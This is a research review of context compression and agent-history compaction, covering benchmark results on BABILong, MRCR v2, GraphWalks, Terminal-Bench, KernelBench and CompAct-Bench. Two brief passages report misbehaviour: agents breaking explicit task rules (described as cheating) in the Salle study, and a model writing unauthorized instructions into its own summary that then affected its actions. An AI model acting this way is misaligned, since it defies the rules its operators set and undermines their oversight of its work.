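Sonnet's loss of 0.112 on MRCR v2 is harder to explain, because the response it had to reproduce was still in the prompt. Over 50 conversations, the loss is equivalent to five or six answers dropping from a perfect score to zero, or a larger number getting somewhat worse. Arjmandi attributes it to context in the deleted exchanges that was not marked as evidence. But the task only involves copying an earlier response, so it isn't obvious how that context would help.

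The other exchanges may have helped Sonnet keep track of which story was which. The repeated requests are identical, so a model can tell the third lighthouse story from the second only by its position in the conversation. Deleting the exchanges between them brings the stories closer together, which may make them easier to confuse, and a model that copies the wrong story gets a low score even if the copy is perfect.

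The answer format could also explain Sonnet's bad answers. Each answer has to start with a random string of ten characters, and an answer that omits it can score zero. Comparing the bad answers with the other stories in the same conversation would show which explanation is right.

Haiku's score on the same shortened conversations rose by 0.198, the largest gain in the experiment. This gain was not significant after correction, although its own 95% confidence interval ran from 0.055 to 0.335. Opus's interval ran from −0.213 to 0.091. Fifty samples are too few to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss for either model.

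### How far these results set a ceiling

Arjmandi's programs kept all of the evidence at 4x compression, so the scores approximate the best result that deletion could achieve at this length on these tasks. A compressor in ordinary use would do worse, because it has to predict which text is evidence. The GraphWalks program found the evidence by solving the problem, and the MRCR program looked up the position of the correct response in the dataset. The BABILong program needed only a list of words to find the relevant statements, but evidence in real documents can seldom be identified by such a small vocabulary.

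The break-even formula from the first section gives the share of BABILong questions for which a compressor would have to preserve the evidence to improve accuracy. Using scores after blind removal to estimate accuracy without the evidence, that share is about 62% for Haiku and Sonnet, 97% for GPT-5.5 and 98% for Opus. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because some of the necessary facts survived blind removal. Beaver preserved the evidence for at most 61% of questions in Hu and colleagues' tests, where compression was milder.

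Arjmandi explains the lack of improvement in Opus and GPT-5.5 by saying that both were already at their ceiling on the full input. This is plausible for GPT-5.5, which got 93% of the BABILong questions right. Opus got only 72%, and its scores on particular kinds of question show plenty of room for improvement. Each score here comes from 20 questions, and the full-input scores are from the distractor-only run:

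| Facts needed | Length of prompt | Full input | Blind removal, 4x | Distractor-only removal, 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No book text | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| One | 32,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Two | No book text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Two | 32,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Three | 32,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On two-fact questions, Opus got 18 of 20 right without any book text and 8 of 20 when the prompt had 32,000 tokens, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Deleting three quarters of the long prompt while keeping all the facts did not help. On three-fact questions at 32,000 tokens, Opus scored the same whether or not the method protected the evidence, so it probably got many of its right answers by guessing among the six places.

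The likely reason is that distractor-only removal left a lot of book text behind. Cutting a 32,000-token prompt by three quarters leaves about 8,000 tokens. The statements fit into the 2,000-token prompts, so at least three quarters of what remained was still book text. Removing all of it might have raised Opus's score on two-fact questions by as much as 50 points. The removal was perfect only in that it never deleted evidence, so a compressor that found the facts and deleted nearly everything else could beat these results.

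Distractor-only removal also left the rival statements in place. In the example about Mary, the program kept the outdated statement that she went to the kitchen, which suggests a wrong answer, because it kept every statement of that kind. It also kept all the lighthouse stories when only one was correct. Rival statements caused nearly all the harm in Yinuo Liu's lookup experiment, so the gains could be larger in documents that contain many of them, if a compressor could remove the incorrect ones.

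In these tests, removing the rivals would come close to answering the question. A compressor must work out where Mary is before it can delete all her earlier locations, and it must count the stories before it can delete every one except the third. In ordinary use, rivals can sometimes be removed before anybody asks a question. If a folder holds five drafts of a contract and the signed version, software could discard the drafts by their file names, removing five sets of outdated dates and prices. Arjmandi's experiment does not measure how much that would help.

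The tests also did not cover very long prompts. The median input was about 7,000 tokens for BABILong, 50,000 for MRCR v2 and 68,000 for GraphWalks, far below the million tokens that the largest models accept. All the tests were in English and generated by software.

### Room for improvement in the newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and developers now test them at lengths where Arjmandi did not. OpenAI published the MRCR v2 scores below, for conversations with eight copies of the request, and Google DeepMind published the GraphWalks scores, for the same kind of search that Arjmandi used:

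| Model | MRCR v2, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | MRCR v2, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | GraphWalks search, 256,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 96.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 84.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 65.0% |

The room for improvement on MRCR v2 shrank quickly. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed GPT-5.4 at 36.6% between 512,000 and a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5% at a million and Claude Opus 4.6 at 76%. Perfect compression could have added up to 63 points to GPT-5.4's score. For GPT-6 Astra, it could add at most 3.7 points at the longest setting and nothing at the shorter one.

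The table leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the latest releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the general ability index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so its long-context scores are probably no lower. Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 has no long-context test, so Fable 5.1's scores are the nearest guide.

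Most models still have room to improve on GraphWalks, though how much is uncertain. The blog Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 on this kind of search at a million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An older version therefore scored 14 points higher in one company's test than a newer version did in another's. The two companies probably used different samples or settings, so the gaps between models in the table may partly come from those differences.

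Comparing two tasks within Anthropic's results avoids this problem. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the nodes that link directly to a given node. It scored 18 points lower on the multi-step search at the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. The model still has difficulty following a chain of links, where a mistake at one step spoils the later ones.

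High scores on these tests don't rule out other kinds of harm. For example, neither MRCR v2 nor GraphWalks would detect the shortened reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues found.

GraphWalks, the test with the most room for improvement, is hard for a compressor. A link five steps from the starting node has no visible connection to the question, so a method that scores each link separately would have no basis for keeping it. Arjmandi's program kept the right links only because it ran the search, and a compressor that could do the same would make the model's answer unnecessary.

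## Shortening the working history of AI agents

An AI agent feeds its whole history back to the model at every step, so even a one-sentence request can lead to a very long input. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, and the model has processed about 10 million input tokens in total.

A model rejects any request that exceeds its window, so the harness (the program that sends the requests and runs the tools) has to shorten the history before the agent can continue. This is called compaction. Harnesses usually trigger it when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The coding agent Pi, for example, uses a model to summarize the older messages under headings such as goal, progress and key decisions, and keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word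 (Earendil, *How Compaction Works in Pi*, 2026).

A harness can also drop old text by a fixed rule, for example by deleting long tool results. This leaves gaps, but the remaining text keeps its original wording. A summary can cover more of the history in the same space, but the model that writes it may make mistakes. Both methods change the beginning of the prompt, so the provider has to process most of the prompt again instead of reading it from the cache.

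Shortening a history could also improve accuracy by removing the agent's own errors. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) retells how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing Pokémon, spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. In the 1996 game the guard wants lemonade, which the 2004 remake changed to tea. Deleting the mistake might have freed the agent, but a summary could just as easily have listed "find the tea" as the next step. *System 2 Attention* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), an early attempt to clean up inputs, had a model rewrite its prompt without the irrelevant parts and then answer from the result.

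### CliffCompaction: original words or nothing

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, present a method that never rewrites anything. It lets the history grow to a set limit and then applies these rules:

- The system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns stay unchanged.
- Tool results of up to 500 characters stay, and longer ones go.
- Each tool call shrinks to a short signature, such as the command or the name of the file.
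- The agent's written thoughts keep their first 300 characters.

The rules mostly affect tool calls and their results, which made up 84% of the history in the runs that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed. An invented debugging session shows how the outcome can differ from a summary:

| In the history | After CliffCompaction | In a careless summary |
|---|---|---|
| Thought: "The crash may come from the date parser." | Unchanged | "The date parser causes the crash." |
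| Tool call: open dates.py | Unchanged | "Read dates.py." |
| Result: 9,000 characters of code | Gone | "It converts dates to UTC." |
| Tool call: run the tests | Unchanged | – |
| Result: "1 failed, 41 passed" | Unchanged | "One test fails." |

CliffCompaction also builds each new compacted block only from the history added since the previous compaction, and it discards the previous block. A summarizer normally folds the old summary into the new one, so an early error can survive indefinitely. With CliffCompaction, an early fact disappears at the second compaction unless the agent has mentioned it again since the first.

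Nguyen and colleagues argue that visible gaps are safer than a smooth summary, because the agent notices what is missing and looks it up. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with the history limited to 16,000 tokens. Compared with using the full history, Kimi K2.7 reopened files about 5.0 more times per task with CliffCompaction and 2.4 more times with summaries. The scores support the argument weakly. CliffCompaction beat summaries by 1.1 points with Kimi K2.7 and 2.3 with GLM 5.2, but dropping the oldest turns scored slightly higher than either method.

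### A cleaner history or more attempts

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A typical run needs well under 100,000 tokens, so the full history usually fits in the windows of the two models tested, 256,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 and 200,000 for GLM 5.1. These are the percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt, with the spread between runs:

| Model and method | Full history | 32,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit | 8,000-token limit |
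|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, CliffCompaction | 59.2 ± 3.4 | 61.4 ± 4.3 | 61.4 ± 1.3 | 50.0 ± 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.6, summaries | 59.2 ± 3.4 | 58.4 ± 2.6 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 43.0 ± 4.4 |
| GLM 5.1, CliffCompaction | 49.8 ± 3.4 | 53.2 ± 5.3 | 54.3 ± 2.4 | 44.9 ± 3.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that removing stale text sometimes helps the agent. But Kimi's gain of 2.3 points amounts to two tasks, which is less than the usual difference between runs. GLM's gain of 4.5 points at the 16,000-token limit is more promising.

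The gain disappears on SWE-bench Verified, which has more tasks and so gives steadier scores. At a 32,000-token limit, three models scored slightly higher than with the full history and three scored lower. At 16,000 tokens, all five models tested lost between 1.3 and 2.3 points.

The paper's headline gain of more than 10 points on Terminal-Bench comes from making three attempts at each task instead of one. A small classifier then picks one of the three, using clues such as the number of steps and how much of the code also appears in the other attempts. Compaction makes this affordable, because the model no longer rereads a long history at every step. For Kimi K2.6, with the compacted history limited to 16,000 tokens, the results were:

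| History | One attempt | Three attempts, classifier picks | At least one of three correct | Cost of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 59.2% | 64.0% | 70.8% | $91.65 |
| Compacted | 61.4% | 69.7% | 74.2% | $58.01 |

The shorter history accounts for 2.3 points of the 10.5-point rise from 59.2% to 69.7% in a single run, and the extra attempts account for the other 8.2. The saving from the shorter history doesn't fully cover those attempts, because three compacted attempts cost 1.9 times as much as one full-history run, which costs $30.55.

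Even the 69.7% may be too high, because the classifier learned from another model's attempts at the same 89 tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a classifier only on tasks left out of its training, the compacted attempts reached about 64% and the full-history ones about 61%. The rise over a single full-history run is then about 5 points. In another check, a classifier trained on a quarter of the tasks reached 68.5% over all 89, and the paper doesn't explain why the two checks disagree.

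The money saved by shortening an agent's history can fund extra attempts to raise accuracy, but this works only if the savings are large. On SWE-bench Verified, compacting the history to 16,000 tokens made each Kimi K2.6 attempt only 7% cheaper. Three attempts with the full history reached 78.0% accuracy for $284, while five with the compacted history reached 77.0% for $440.

### Continuing after the window is full

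The largest gains come from KernelBench, where an agent writes programs for graphics chips and tries to make them run faster than the standard PyTorch versions. Nguyen and colleagues let the agent keep improving each of 50 programs, and some histories grew beyond a million tokens. Without compaction, an agent had to stop when its 256,000-token window was full. This happened in 98% of runs with Kimi K2.7, after a median of 99 steps, and in 76% with Kimi K2.6, after 122. The average speedups were:

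| Model | No compaction, up to 200 steps | CliffCompaction, 200 steps | CliffCompaction, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 1.30x | 2.23x | 3.58x |
| Kimi K2.6, on a different chip | 1.51x | 1.87x | 2.48x |

Compaction helped here mainly by giving the agent more time to work, much as it helped models that would otherwise have read truncated documents. The results don't show that the agent worked better with a short history than with a long one over the same number of steps. Dropping text instead of summarizing it also made little difference, since ordinary summaries reached 3.47x over 400 steps with Kimi K2.7 at almost the same cost.

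### CompAct-Bench: interrupting successful runs

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what compaction can destroy. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software problems and 25 office tasks. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models compact the history. The original agent then continued from the compacted history, with its files as they were when the run was stopped. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had used.

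Every model had to shorten the history about 10x, so that none could do better just by writing more. Chen and colleagues also checked how closely three of the models could hit target lengths from 20x to 1.25x, but they measured accuracy only at 10x. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model that compacted the history | Search | Coding | Office | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
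| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
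| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

Comparing the average of 56.7% with the original 100% exaggerates the harm. The tasks were chosen because an agent had solved them three times in a row, and they would not all be solved a fourth time. The limit on actions is also strict, and more than nine in ten failures came from reaching it. Chen and colleagues don't report results for agents continuing from the full history under the same limit, which would show how much of the loss compaction caused.

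The compaction was also harsher than usual. Complete coding histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, and Pi would have kept a history of that length word for word. For coding runs interrupted a quarter of the way through, the compacted version was about 230 tokens long.

Chen and colleagues did test the opposite extreme, in which the agent continued with no history at all:

| Point of interruption | Search, no history | Search, compacted | Coding, no history | Coding, compacted |
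|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

A coding agent saves its progress in files, so it can recover much of what compaction removes. A search agent's findings exist only in the history, so later compaction can remove more of them. Within each type of task, the length of the history made almost no difference to success.

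### Omitted information and distorted state

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list what an agent would need to know at each interruption, about 28 items per task, and compare the list with each compacted history. Compaction preserved 69.1% of these items, dropped 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

An agent that lacks information tends to repeat work it has already completed. Among failed runs, this was 18 points more common when the compacted history had left out an important fact. Repeating work can use up the remaining actions even if the agent makes no other mistake.

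Distortion misleads the agent about the task. In the debugging example, the careless summary presented a guess about the date parser as a finding. An agent that relies on it might rewrite the parser and stop without testing the guess. Chen and colleagues found an unresolved idea recorded as settled in 56.7% of the runs that failed before using up their actions, and in 46.0% of those that ran out. But the percentages imply only 67 early failures, so a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

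One search run shows how summaries can harm or help an agent. The agent had to identify a literary critic, and its 145 rounds of results included junk pages that presented the question as a crossword clue. Qwen 3.7 Plus's summary therefore gave the answer's length as seven letters. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the same history listed a relevant article that the agent had never opened and marked it as unconfirmed. With that summary, the agent finished in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run. Compaction helped here because the summarizer did part of the research, which can also happen when a compressor merges facts from different pages.

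Some omissions from a summary don't affect the agent's score. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. Despite an explicit instruction to preserve constraints in summaries, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Agents that broke the rules had begun before the first summary, so compaction did not start the cheating, but it can lead an agent to break a rule that is no longer in its context.

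The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. CliffCompaction avoids part of this problem by keeping the original task description in full. But its published algorithm has no step for keeping instructions that a user adds later, unless they are among the most recent turns.

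A summary can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, gave two models the management discussions from 300 quarterly company reports and asked whether each was bearish, neutral or bullish about the company. The models changed 7.0% of their decisions when they reread the full text, and 31.5% when they instead read a summary by GPT-5.4 mini that was about 24 times shorter.

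The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing qualifications to summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of those decisions changed back, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. Asking the summarizer to keep qualifications lowered the share of changed decisions to 21.2%, while LLMLingua, which shortened the text to about the same length, changed 49.8%. The study compared decisions with those made from the full text, not with what later happened to the companies, so a changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

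### Models that edit their own history

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) store an agent's history in a file that the model can edit with ordinary commands, instead of leaving compaction to the harness. The model can delete a failed search, correct a single line or keep a running list of findings. One model wrote a small program to shorten old search results and used it 37 times.

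Most of the reported gains needed no training. With a 32,000-token limit, editing the working history let Qwen3.6-27B answer 59.4% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, compared with about 53% when the harness had it write summaries. Editing also used 21.5% less computation. On a set of command-line tasks, the two methods scored the same, but editing used 30% less computation.

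The 47.6% relative improvement that Shao and colleagues report for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B came from reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 28.8% to 42.5%. The same training raised the version that writes summaries instead of editing from 34.7% to 42.1%, so the main advantage of editing was that it used 39% less computation per question.

The gains over summaries probably came from the model making better choices about what to keep, rather than from a shorter history, since both methods had the same limit. These comparisons don't show whether an edited history beats a full one when the full one fits in the window. Editing also carries a risk. Shao and colleagues cite cases reported by OpenAI in which a model wrote unauthorized instructions into its own summary, and these then affected what it did.

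*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The agents searched a large collection of documents to answer 90 questions about US government finances. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% correctly when it decided for itself what to summarize, and 21% when the harness summarized everything except the initial instructions and the last ten events. The gains from letting models decide shrank as the limit rose. Claude Opus 5.5 chose to summarize its history in only 4% of tasks.

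### When the full history still fits

Shortening an agent's history has clearly worked better than keeping all of it only when the full history no longer fit in the context window, as on KernelBench. There is some evidence from Terminal-Bench that shortening also helps when the full history still fits, but the gain is two to four tasks out of 89, and scores on SWE-bench Verified fell slightly at the same limit.

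Salle and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing how early compaction began. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, with no measurable difference. If old text were doing much harm, the earlier compaction should have raised their scores. GPT-5.4 averaged at least 15 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens and no more than two at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction. Its score for reproducing machine-learning papers was 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later.

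The tests had two runs per task and only three papers to reproduce, so they could have missed a modest gain or loss. They also favored compaction because the goal never changed and the agents could reread their own files.

Devoto and colleagues found that compacting early lowered some models' scores. They normally told models to wait until 85% of the limit was in use. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically began compacting at 29% of a 128,000-token limit. At limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness compacted the history at 80% of the limit, a difference of roughly seven questions out of 90. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change.

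Anthropic reports the most favorable figure, a 29% improvement on an internal search test from clearing old tool results. Salle and colleagues cite this figure without saying whether the uncleared histories would have fitted in the context window. In their own tests, clearing old tool results did no better than summarizing alone. On this evidence, compacting an agent's history before the context window fills is worthwhile to save money, but there is not yet good reason to expect it to improve the agent's work.
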